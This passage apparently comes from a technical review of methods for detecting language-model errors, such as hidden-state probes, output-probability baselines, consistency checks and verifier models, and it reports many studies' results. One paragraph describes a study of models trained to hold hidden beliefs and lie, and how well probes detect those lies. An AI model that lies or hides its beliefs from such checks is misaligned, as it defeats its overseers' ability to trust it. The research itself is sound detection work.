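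In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They closely reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results, then replaced the random false values with ones that the model found plausible, which lowered Llama-2-7B's best average accuracy to between 74% and 77%. They also trained and tested probes on answers that Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7B had given to trivia questions. Average accuracy was only 56% to 59%, compared with about 50% for guessing, and adjusting the threshold did not help.

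The result is weak whether measured by accuracy or AUROC. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 59% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63.

One reason for the low figure is that Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in about half of ten samples, so a probe could no longer score well by telling easy questions from very hard ones. But Gekhman and colleagues' measure also removes that advantage, and Orgad's probes did well on trivia questions where right and wrong answers compete, so two other differences may matter more. Servedio and colleagues used older models, and they followed the original method of reading the last token. They also discarded answers shorter than five tokens, so the last token may often have come well after the name or date that made the answer right or wrong. Rerunning their test on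 the exact answer tokens would show how much the choice of token explains.

Their questions are also ones that the model answers correctly half the time, so repeated sampling reveals its uncertainty. Consistency checks miss the errors that a model repeats every time. If a probe performs poorly on these questions, that doesn't establish that probes perform poorly on repeated errors.

Researchers can also test for unexpressed knowledge without using hidden states. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as stored if the model can reproduce it in its original context, and as known only if the model can recall it however the question is phrased. The study's title describes recall as the bottleneck, but some gap between stored and known facts is unsurprising, because one success is enough to count a fact as stored and one failure is enough to rule it out as known. *On the Tip of the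 Tongue* (2026) describes a more controlled test, which supplies the first token of the correct answer and compares the result with supplying equally probable first tokens of wrong answers. Such tests support the idea that models store facts they fail to recall, but they don't show that a probe can find those facts.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Wang ran the most direct test of whether probes detect errors that repeated sampling misses. Wang took every wrong FinQA answer and a random subset of the correct ones, and had the model answer each question eight more times at a temperature of 0.7. An answer counted as unanimous if all eight new ones matched it. Between 15% and 23% of the unanimous answers were wrong, depending on the model. By Wang's counts, these made up about 62% of Qwen's errors, 44% of Gemma's and 13% of Llama's.

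Wang then tested how well each detector separated unanimous errors from unanimous correct answers, a cleaner comparison that Tan and colleagues did not make.

The four output-level signals were the model's self-assessment and three scores based on token probabilities. Wang also trained a classifier on all four, using the same labels as the probe, which addresses the objection about training. The table gives the AUROC among unanimous answers.

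| Dataset and model | Unanimous errors | Best single output signal | Trained combination | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3-8B | 1,137 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| FinQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 329 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| FinQA, Gemma-2-9B | 861 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3-8B | 74 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| TAT-QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
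| TAT-QA, Gemma-2-9B | 72 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On FinQA, the probe on the answer beat the best single output signal by 0.13 to 0.15 and the trained combination by 0.11 to 0.16. All the confidence intervals exclude zero. On TAT-QA, it beat the best single signal by 0.06 to 0.12, but this result is inconclusive because there were so few errors that two of the three intervals include zero.

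A program graded the reasoning as well as the answers, so Wang could compare kinds of error. The most common kind, making up between 38% and 53% of the unanimous errors, was the computation error, in which the model picked out the right numbers but reported a wrong result. In another 11% to 12%, only the sign was wrong. On these two kinds, the probe scored between 0.70 and 0.81, while the trained combination scored between 0.47 and 0.61. The probe's lead was smaller when the model had read the wrong line or period, with scores of 0.66 to 0.76 against the combination's 0.57 to 0.69.

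Much of the signal is present before the model answers. A probe on the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73 on the unanimous FinQA answers. Including the answer in the probe's input added 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma, and almost nothing for Llama. The probe's predictions therefore depend mostly on whether the question is of a kind the model tends to get wrong, and only partly on the particular answer.

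*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a different balance between question difficulty and answer-specific information in models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states did little to improve predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty, but they still distinguished correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Probes therefore pick up at least some information about the particular answer, as Gekhman's within-question results also indicate.

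Wang's output signals did not include a classifier that reads the question and response. The probe on the random network reached 0.625 using surface features alone, although Wang measured this on a sample of all answers rather than on unanimous ones. A good text classifier might therefore close part of the gap.

### What hidden states add to the output

The model computes its token probabilities from the last hidden state, so that state contains at least as much information as the probabilities do. The practical value of a probe depends on how much more information about errors the state contains, and on whether the probe can learn to extract it from a few thousand labelled answers.

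Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *InternalInspector I2*, derived a condition under which hidden states must add something to the question X and the answer Y:

I(C; Θ | X, Y) ≥ Δ − ε

The left side is the information that the internal states Θ give about C, whether the model's answer is correct, to someone who has already read the question and that answer. Δ measures how much more the internal states reveal about the true answer than the model's own answer does. ε is the uncertainty about the true answer that remains after learning the model's answer and whether it is correct. It is 0 for a true-or-false question but can be large for an open question, since learning that "Caerleon" is wrong leaves many other towns possible.

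The inequality makes the assumption explicit but doesn't prove the conclusion, because the hidden-knowledge dispute is about whether Δ is large. It also counts only the text as output, so hidden states could satisfy it without adding any information beyond the token probabilities.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a case where the probabilities held most of the information. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, which looks like a striking case of hidden knowledge. They then computed a margin from the output alone:

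m = logit of "YES" − logit of "NO"

The margin was positive for every conclusion but usually larger for valid ones, and its AUROC was 0.89. Moving the cut-off from zero to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the AUROC was 0.98 for the margin and 0.99 for the probe.

This bias in the final output is the same kind that Xie and colleagues corrected in earlier layers. It can make a probe look far better than a model's answers, but it does not explain Gekhman's results, because K depends only on the order of the scores, and adding a constant to every score does not change that order. The margin also did not always come close to the probe. When Villuri and colleagues asked for the final position after a short series of moves on a grid, the probe scored 0.70 and the margin 0.59.

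For answers that a model writes freely, Villuri and colleagues found that a classifier using ten features of the answer's text matched or beat probes on new data. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), by contrast, reports that adding a probe's score to eleven features of the reasoning text, including how often the model checked its work or went back on a step, still raised AUROC. A probe's value evidently depends on the task and on how much of the output the baseline uses.

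Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, therefore built a baseline from nearly everything outside the hidden states. It has five blocks:

- the identity of the answer, such as the letter chosen
- surface form, such as length
- the text of the answer
- signals from generation, including token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples
- the text of the prompt

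They fitted a separate logistic classifier to each block, then trained another to combine the five scores. Adding a sixth score, from a probe, gave the quantity of interest:

gain = AUROC(five blocks + hidden states) − AUROC(five blocks)

The experiments tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two computer security tasks. One was multiple choice. In the other, open recall, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to write its catalogue identifier. An open recall answer counted as an error only if it contained a nonexistent identifier, so a real identifier for the wrong entry counted as correct.

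| Task and model | Hidden states alone | Five blocks | Five blocks and hidden states | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open recall, Qwen | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open recall, Llama | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. In the multiple-choice baseline, the text block held only the chosen option. Llama usually wrote an explanation too, and when Li and colleagues added this full response to the baseline, Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Qwen's gain barely changed because it usually returned just a letter.

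On open recall, the probes were strongest alone but added least to the baseline. One reason is that Qwen's baseline already had an AUROC of 0.989, so even a perfect detector could add only 0.011. The identifier alone gave 0.983. The same identifiers could appear in both training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones were invented.

The gains on the two tasks are much more similar when measured relative to the baseline's ranking errors. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order is 1 minus AUROC. For Llama, hidden states reduced this share by about one-seventh on open recall, from 2.9% to 2.5%, and by about one-sixth on multiple choice with the full response included, from 23.1% to 19.3%. Most of the tenfold difference between the AUROC gains of 0.004 and 0.039 therefore comes from the difference in baseline AUROC.

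The other reason is that the probe and the output signals overlap, as Li and colleagues' results without the generation signals show. On multiple choice with Qwen, removing those signals cut the baseline from 0.820 to 0.568 and raised the gain from 0.029 to 0.257, but the full detector got worse, falling from 0.849 to 0.825. The gain grew because the hidden states were now supplying information that the token probabilities and repeated samples had supplied before.

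### Unanimous answers and all answers together

Wang's leads of 0.11 to 0.16 are larger than Li and colleagues' gains of 0.002 to 0.060 because they measure different things. Wang's headline figures compare a probe with output signals among unanimous answers, where those signals carry little information. Li and colleagues measure how much a probe adds to the output signals across all answers, including many that those signals already mark as doubtful.

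In Wang's data, the probe's lead over the trained combination shrank to 0.08 for Qwen, 0.05 for Gemma and 0.02 for Llama when all FinQA answers were counted. The leads fall in this order because the models differ in how many of their answers are unanimous. AUROC compares each error with each correct answer, and both answers are unanimous in about 57% of these pairs for Qwen, 38% for Gemma and 7% for Llama. Llama's probe had the largest lead among unanimous answers, but it has so few of these pairs that they hardly affect its overall score.

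One can also apply Li and colleagues' definition of gain to Wang's results by adding the probe to the trained combination instead of comparing the two. Over all answers, this gives a gain of 0.04 to 0.09 on FinQA and 0.01 to 0.02 on TAT-QA. The TAT-QA gains fall within the range Li and colleagues found, but the FinQA gains are mostly higher, perhaps because Wang's baseline had no text or repeated samples, or because multi-step arithmetic leaves more errors that are not visible in the output.

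A small gain across all answers can therefore coexist with a substantial gain on the errors that consistency checks miss. It is still uncertain how large the second gain would be against a baseline as full as the five blocks. Agreement among samples would no longer help that baseline on unanimous answers, but the text of the question and the response still could. Li and colleagues tried to analyze answers separately by confidence, but did not obtain valid estimates.

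## What probes detect and where they fail

A correctness probe can use any feature of the hidden states that accompanied correct answers in the probe's training data. That feature might be the truth of the answer, how much the model has learned about a person, how often two names appear together in the model's training text, or the format of the question. These features are usually correlated, so a high AUROC doesn't show which one the probe detects. To find out, researchers need cases where the features don't coincide, such as wrong answers about famous people.

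### Errors that rest on a learned association

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, and not whether its answer is true. They illustrate this with Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. The link between the two helps a model complete a sentence whose right answer is Chicago. But given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the same link can produce "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". (Their example of a correct completion has Obama studying in Chicago. Obama actually taught law there, so "worked in" would be a better example.)

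Right and wrong completions about Obama's birthplace would come from nearly the same computation. Early layers add information about Obama to the vectors for his name, attention in the middle layers carries it to the end of the prompt, and later layers select a city. By contrast, a model that has learned little about Brenda Johnston might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", a guess that hardly depends on the name.

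Cheang and colleagues separated these two kinds of error by blocking attention from the subject's tokens and measuring how much the output distribution changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Chen and colleagues used to compare layers. If we treat all other tokens as one, the divergence is 0.48 when blocking cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 0.80 to 0.05, but only 0.004 when it cuts "Portland" from 0.10 to 0.06. Cheang and colleagues classified a wrong answer as association-driven if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated if it was below.

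The Obama prompts were an illustration, and the experiment itself used 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 association-driven errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so 16% of its errors were association-driven. The share was 14% for Mistral-7B.

Association-driven errors were more common for well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least-viewed group, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were association-driven errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. The association-driven share of all errors rose from about 1% to 29%. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, these errors will matter more in practice than their overall share suggests.

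The researchers then trained separate detectors for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA.

| Signal | Association-driven errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
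| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The geometry of the hidden states helps explain the difference. At layer 25, the last-token states of unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with one another, compared with about 0.2 among association-driven errors and among correct answers. When little information about the subject reaches the last token, its state mostly reflects the wording that the prompts share, so the states form a cluster that a probe can easily find. The states of association-driven errors don't cluster this way and largely overlap with those of correct answers.

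The way Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors also affects these scores. Every unassociated error lies below the average divergence of correct answers. If about half of the correct answers lie above that average, a detector that flagged low divergence would have an AUROC of about 0.75 or more. Every association-driven error lies above the average, so a detector that flagged high divergence could also reach about 0.75. The probe may therefore have reached 0.69 on these errors without detecting whether answers were true. A detector for both kinds of error could not gain this advantage on both at once, which may be why training on a mixture lowered the AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

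Other choices in the experiment may have made probes look worse than they are. Cheang and colleagues use "last token" to mean the last token of the prompt, so their probes probably had no access to the answer, where Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal. The last-token probe also used the final layer, although earlier layers worked better in several other studies. The experiment is still good evidence that association-driven errors are harder to detect, but 0.69 is not an upper limit on probe performance.

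Training the model to refuse questions led to a similar result. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced one kind of error and to keep answering 1,000 questions it got right. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of questions that had led to association-driven errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on association-driven errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

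### Are association-driven errors unanimous?

Repeated samples differ only when several answers have an appreciable probability. Cheang and colleagues found that a strong association concentrates the output distribution on a few names, whether the answer is right or wrong, while for unassociated errors the probability is spread over many names. A model may therefore repeat association-driven errors in every sample.

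No study appears to have measured this overlap directly. The closest evidence comes from Cheang and colleagues, who sampled five answers to each prompt at temperature 0.7 and used their consistency as a detector. The detector's AUROC was 0.62 for association-driven errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones, in both LLaMA and Mistral.

These figures limit how many of the errors can have been unanimous. Suppose all unanimous answers receive the highest possible consistency score. As with semantic entropy, a unanimous error can then at best tie with a correct answer. If a share a of the errors is unanimous,

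AUROC ≤ 1 − a/2

Given an AUROC of 0.62, at most about 76% of the association-driven errors were unanimous, so many must have varied, even over five samples. Given an AUROC of 0.84, the limit for unassociated errors is about 33%. Unassociated errors are five times as common, though, so they could still make up most of the unanimous errors. In LLaMA's full set, at most about 1,070 association-driven and 2,400 unassociated errors would be unanimous.

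This is compatible with Wang's finding that probes stay above chance on unanimous errors. Wang's questions required calculations from financial documents, and calculation errors probably have a different cause from errors about facts such as a person's birthplace.

### Varying the strength of an association

Real training text contains many associations at once, and researchers can't set their strength. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, avoided this problem by inventing 20,000 people, each with a birthplace, university, employer and other attributes. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise a program chose it at random. The researchers trained small language models on texts about half of these people, then asked the models for the birthplaces of people from the training texts and of new people made by changing those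 people's middle names.

When ρ was 0, some detectors easily separated answers about the two groups. As ρ rose, the AUROC of the detectors, including linear probes, fell, and at 0.9 most worked poorly. The same happened when Wang and colleagues added the invented facts to an existing language model, SmolLM2-1.7B.

If a surname predicts the birthplace of nine people in ten, a model that has learned this will guess confidently about an unfamiliar person with that surname. But the people with changed middle names do not exist, so they have no true birthplace. The test measures whether a detector can recognise unfamiliar people, which is easier to define than detecting a false statement about a familiar person.

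Wang and colleagues also proved a result for a simplified model that predicts labels of +1 or −1. In one region of the input space, the label is +1 with a probability of 0.99, so the best prediction is

0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · (−1) = 0.98

In another region, both labels are equally likely, and the best prediction is 0. Under certain technical conditions, a model can fit all its training examples and still approach these best predictions on new inputs as the amount of data grows. A detector that flags predictions close to 0 will then catch guesses in that region. But with any fixed threshold below 0.98, it will accept new cases in the first region, including the 1% where the guess is wrong. The proof covers thresholds on the model's confidence. It does not directly cover probes, which could use other information in the hidden states.

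For real models, the researchers estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia:

J = articles that mention both entities / articles that mention at least one

A model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It answered "Association for Computing Machinery" instead of "American Academy of Arts and Sciences". J between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer was 0.0785, about eight times its value for the right answer.

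Wang and colleagues sorted answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, into five groups by J. As J rose, GPT-5 and three other models gave more consistent answers over ten runs. All the detectors became less accurate as J rose in GPT-OSS-20B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest J. This fits the idea that associations produce consistent errors, but the reported consistency is averaged over the answers in each group, so correct answers may account for part of the rise.

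### New datasets and negated statements

A probe can also learn a shortcut from the way researchers assembled a dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports one in RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked statements that the supplied text did not support. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising articles and describing structured data. LLaMA-2-7B made at least one unsupported statement in 86% of its data descriptions, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

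A rule that flagged every data description and nothing else, regardless of what the responses said, had an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector based on attention and feed-forward activity, scored 0.73 overall, but only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data descriptions. Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored 0.70. A linear probe could identify the data-description task perfectly from the hidden states, so any detector trained on the combined dataset could have learned to recognise the task.

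Dubanowska and colleagues then tested detectors on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, after training or tuning them on RAGTruth.

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Detectors trained on one RAGTruth task also gave weak results on another, so the different mix of tasks can't explain the whole failure. They had to judge whether an answer matched a supplied text, which may require different information than judging an answer from memory.

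Probes may also learn a shortcut that fails on negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), cited by Dubanowska and colleagues, found that the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probe fell to chance on such sentences. A probe trained only on sentences without negation, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1", could learn to detect "true and contains no negation", because this fits the training labels as well as "true" does. It would then reject "Hydrogen does not have an atomic number of 5", which is true. If half of the negated sentences are true, rejecting them all gives an accuracy of 50%. The result shows that the probe is not a general truth detector, but it doesn't show what the probe learned, because other shortcuts could also produce chance accuracy.

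### Probes trained for consistency instead of truth

All the probes described so far learn from answers that someone has marked right or wrong. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without such labels. It relies on the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

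1. Turn each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's hidden state for each version.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state. This removes most of the difference due to the words themselves.
4. Fit a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising

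loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't sum to 1. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25, and if both are 0.9, it is 1.45. After training, the probe predicts "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ exceeds 0.5.

Across ten datasets and five models, this method answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put questions with wrong answers in the prompt, the UnifiedQA model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not fall.

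However, many features other than truth satisfy the same rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this with a short construction. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, and set

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The two probabilities sum to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is 0. The feature could be whether the question contains the word "banana", or it could be the reverse of the truth. Burns and colleagues' training method doesn't determine which direction means "true", so in their evaluation they used whichever direction gave the higher accuracy.

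The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, were meant to separate positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to 50%, and many separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated whether a reviewer called Alice considered the review positive or negative, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

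The hidden states still contained information about the reviews, but the added feature was more prominent. After step 3 removes the most prominent difference, the next most prominent one may not be knowledge, a weakness that *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also describes. Labels would help here because "Banana" does not predict whether a review is positive, but they help much less when the unwanted feature predicts the label, as recall does on ordinary trivia questions.

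In their OpenHalDet benchmark, Li and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search had an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.62 on question answering with four newer models. Azaria and Mitchell's method, trained with labels from the same dataset, scored 0.74 to 0.81.

Labelled probes can also fail to track what a model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested probes on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which Cooney verified in the models' written reasoning. Probes had worked better in more capable models when a prompt induced the model to lie, but they did much worse on these 13 models, possibly because they had partly detected the prompt's influence. A second model that read the written reasoning reached an accuracy of 0.82, averaged over lies and honest answers, but using that reasoning to verify the beliefs favoured this method. The study tested lies, not honest mistakes,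 so it is more relevant to claims about belief than to error detection.

### Evidence in favour of probes

Some probes work on new datasets. Burns and colleagues found that their probes transferred between unrelated tasks. Tan and colleagues' probes stayed well above chance on self-consistent errors outside their training dataset, and Xi and colleagues' trivia probe also ranked mathematics answers well. A quirk of one dataset can't easily explain these results.

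These transfer results are also compatible with Cheang and colleagues' account, however. A probe that detects whether a model is recalling a learned fact would transfer from one set of trivia questions to another, because recall and correctness are correlated in both. Transfer can therefore rule out narrow shortcuts, but it doesn't show that a probe detects truth.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, provide evidence on errors that persist when the question changes. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions, then repeated each one with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings. They sorted questions with a wrong original answer into three categories:

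- A semantic illusion is an error where at least one variant produces the correct answer.
- Expressed uncertainty means that no variant produces the correct answer, but the model says at least once that it is unsure.
- A confabulation is an error where every variant produces a wrong answer and the model never says that it is unsure.

The term "confabulation" is confusing because earlier work on semantic entropy used it for answers that change with the random seed. Kim and colleagues' confabulations also differ from self-consistent errors. In their usage, a model can give a different wrong answer to every variant of a prompt and still confabulate. An error that the model repeats in every sample of one prompt may disappear when the prompt is paraphrased, in which case it is a semantic illusion.

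With ten paraphrases, 36% of the wrong answers were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% expressed uncertainty. When one of the instructions invited the model to admit uncertainty, the share of confabulations fell to 4%. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 34% of confabulations on average without this instruction. With it, they missed 50% of those that remained.

Kim and colleagues then grouped the detectors by the signal they used. Detectors that read the model's internal states caught more confabulations than those that relied on its stated uncertainty or on agreement between samples. They also caught a larger share of confabulations than of semantic illusions, regardless of the number of paraphrases.

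The comparison between groups is weak evidence because it counts how many errors each detector flagged, and a detector that flags more answers of every kind will catch more errors. The groups were also small and overlapped. A difference in how readily detectors flag answers can't explain why the same group caught confabulations more often than semantic illusions, but this finding may also reflect recall. If no wording produces the right answer, the model may never have learned the fact, and many confabulations may be of the unassociated kind that probes detect well. Kim and colleagues did not measure how strongly the answers depended on the subject.

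Gekhman and colleagues' question about the Volvo B58 is better evidence that associations don't always mislead probes. The model wrongly answered "BMW", probably because BMW has an engine called the B58, yet the probe ranked both correct answers above it. This is a single, selected example, but a probe that detected only recall should have failed in a case like this.

### Controls for a probe study

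Each of these shortcuts needs its own control, because a probe can pass one control by using a shortcut that another would detect.

| What the probe might detect | Control |
|---|---|
| How hard the question is | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question |
| The task or format | Report each task separately and test a rule that sees only the task |
| The wording | Train the same probe on a network with random weights, and a classifier on the text |
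| Uncertainty already in the output | Train a baseline on token probabilities with the same labels |
| Particular subjects | Keep each subject's questions together when splitting the data |
| Recall of an association | Report association-driven errors separately |
| The absence of negation | Test negated versions of the statements |
| Features of one dataset | Fix all settings, then test on another dataset |

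A control task measures how much a probe can learn by memorising. Researchers give each subject an arbitrary label, for example by flipping a coin for every person in the dataset, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. They then test the probe on new questions about the same people, because it could only guess the labels of people outside the training set. If this kind of probe reaches 75% accuracy on the arbitrary labels and 80% on correctness, much of its apparent success could come from memorising subjects. That explanation is less likely if it scores 50% on the arbitrary labels.

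Dubanowska and colleagues also recommend testing whether a detector can locate the incorrect part of an answer. A probe that reacts to the task or the question could not do this, since both stay the same throughout the response.

The most informative experiment still missing would combine two existing methods. Cheang and colleagues identified errors driven by association but compared them with correct answers to other questions. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question but did not separate out the errors driven by association. The combined experiment would test, across many questions, whether a probe prefers the correct answer to the associated one, such as "Honolulu" to "Chicago". This would remove differences in difficulty and familiarity, because both answers concern the same person.

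## Using a second model as the dissenting reader

The hidden states of the model that gave an answer reflect what it learned, including its mistaken associations. If the model strongly links a person to the wrong city, a probe on those states may find little evidence against the answer. A verifier model with different training may lack that link, and how it processes the answer can then reveal the error. This works only if the verifier doesn't make the same mistake.

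### A probe on the verifier's hidden states

Tan and colleagues added a verifier because probes on the answering model were weaker on self-consistent errors than on others. The verifier processes the question and the answer in a single pass and writes nothing. One probe turns the answering model's hidden state into an error score s_M, and a separately trained probe turns the verifier's hidden state into an error score s_V. The cross-model probe mixes the two:

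score = (1 − λ) · s_M + λ · s_V

The weight λ runs from 0, which uses only the answering model, to 1, which uses only the verifier. If s_M is 0.2, s_V is 0.8 and λ is 0.85, the score is 0.03 + 0.68 = 0.71. Tan and colleagues tried every multiple of 0.05 and kept the weight that worked best on validation data.

Qwen2.5-14B verified the answers of three of the four models, and Llama-3.1-70B verified those of Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the AUROC on self-consistent errors, with training and testing on the same dataset.

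| Answering model | SciQ: own probe | SciQ: with verifier | TriviaQA: own probe | TriviaQA: with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-12b | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The verifier raised AUROC in every case, by 0.01 to 0.08. The gains were between 0.05 and 0.10 when Tan and colleagues trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on the other. The gains were mostly smaller on inconsistent errors, so the verifier narrowed the gap between the two kinds of error but did not close it.

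One experiment compared four verifiers on the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Same family? | Chosen λ | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | yes | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | no | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | yes | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

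With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the chosen weight was 1, so the final score did not use the answering model's probe. With Llama-3.1-70B, that probe added only 0.005. The large verifiers therefore helped mainly because they were better at detecting errors, and dropping the original probe would have barely changed the results.

The two small verifiers are better evidence that different models supply different information. Each did slightly worse than the original probe on its own, but combining it with the original probe worked better than using either alone. The gain was 0.020 with the Llama verifier and 0.011 with the Qwen one, which fits Tan and colleagues' advice to choose a larger model from a different family. But these results come from one answering model on one dataset, and averaging two imperfect probes often cancels some noise even when both read the same model. Combining two probes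 on different layers of Qwen2.5-7B would show how much of the gain depends on having a second model.

### Measuring how surprising the answer is

Gorbett and Jana use a verifier without training a probe or collecting labels. Their cross-model perplexity is the perplexity of the first model's answer under the verifier's probabilities, as in the earlier example about the Second World War. For a multiple-choice answer of one token, this is just 1 divided by the token's probability, so a probability of 0.02 gives a perplexity of 50. They also computed cross-model entropy, the verifier's average uncertainty at each position of the answer:

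cross-model entropy = −(1/T) · Σₜ Σᵥ p_V(v) · log p_V(v)

Here T is the number of answer tokens and p_V(v) is the verifier's probability for token v. The inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the entropy at a position doesn't depend on which token the first model chose there. If the verifier gives "1941" a probability of 0.98 and "1942" a probability of 0.02, the answer "1942" has a high perplexity but a low entropy.

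The experiments used pairs drawn from seven models, which ranged from 270 million to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy. Results on other tasks were weaker. The table gives averages over pairs in which the verifier's accuracy exceeded the answering model's by more than 5 points.

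| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with a passage | TriviaQA without a passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering model's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Asking the verifier whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Comparing with the verifier's own answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
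| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

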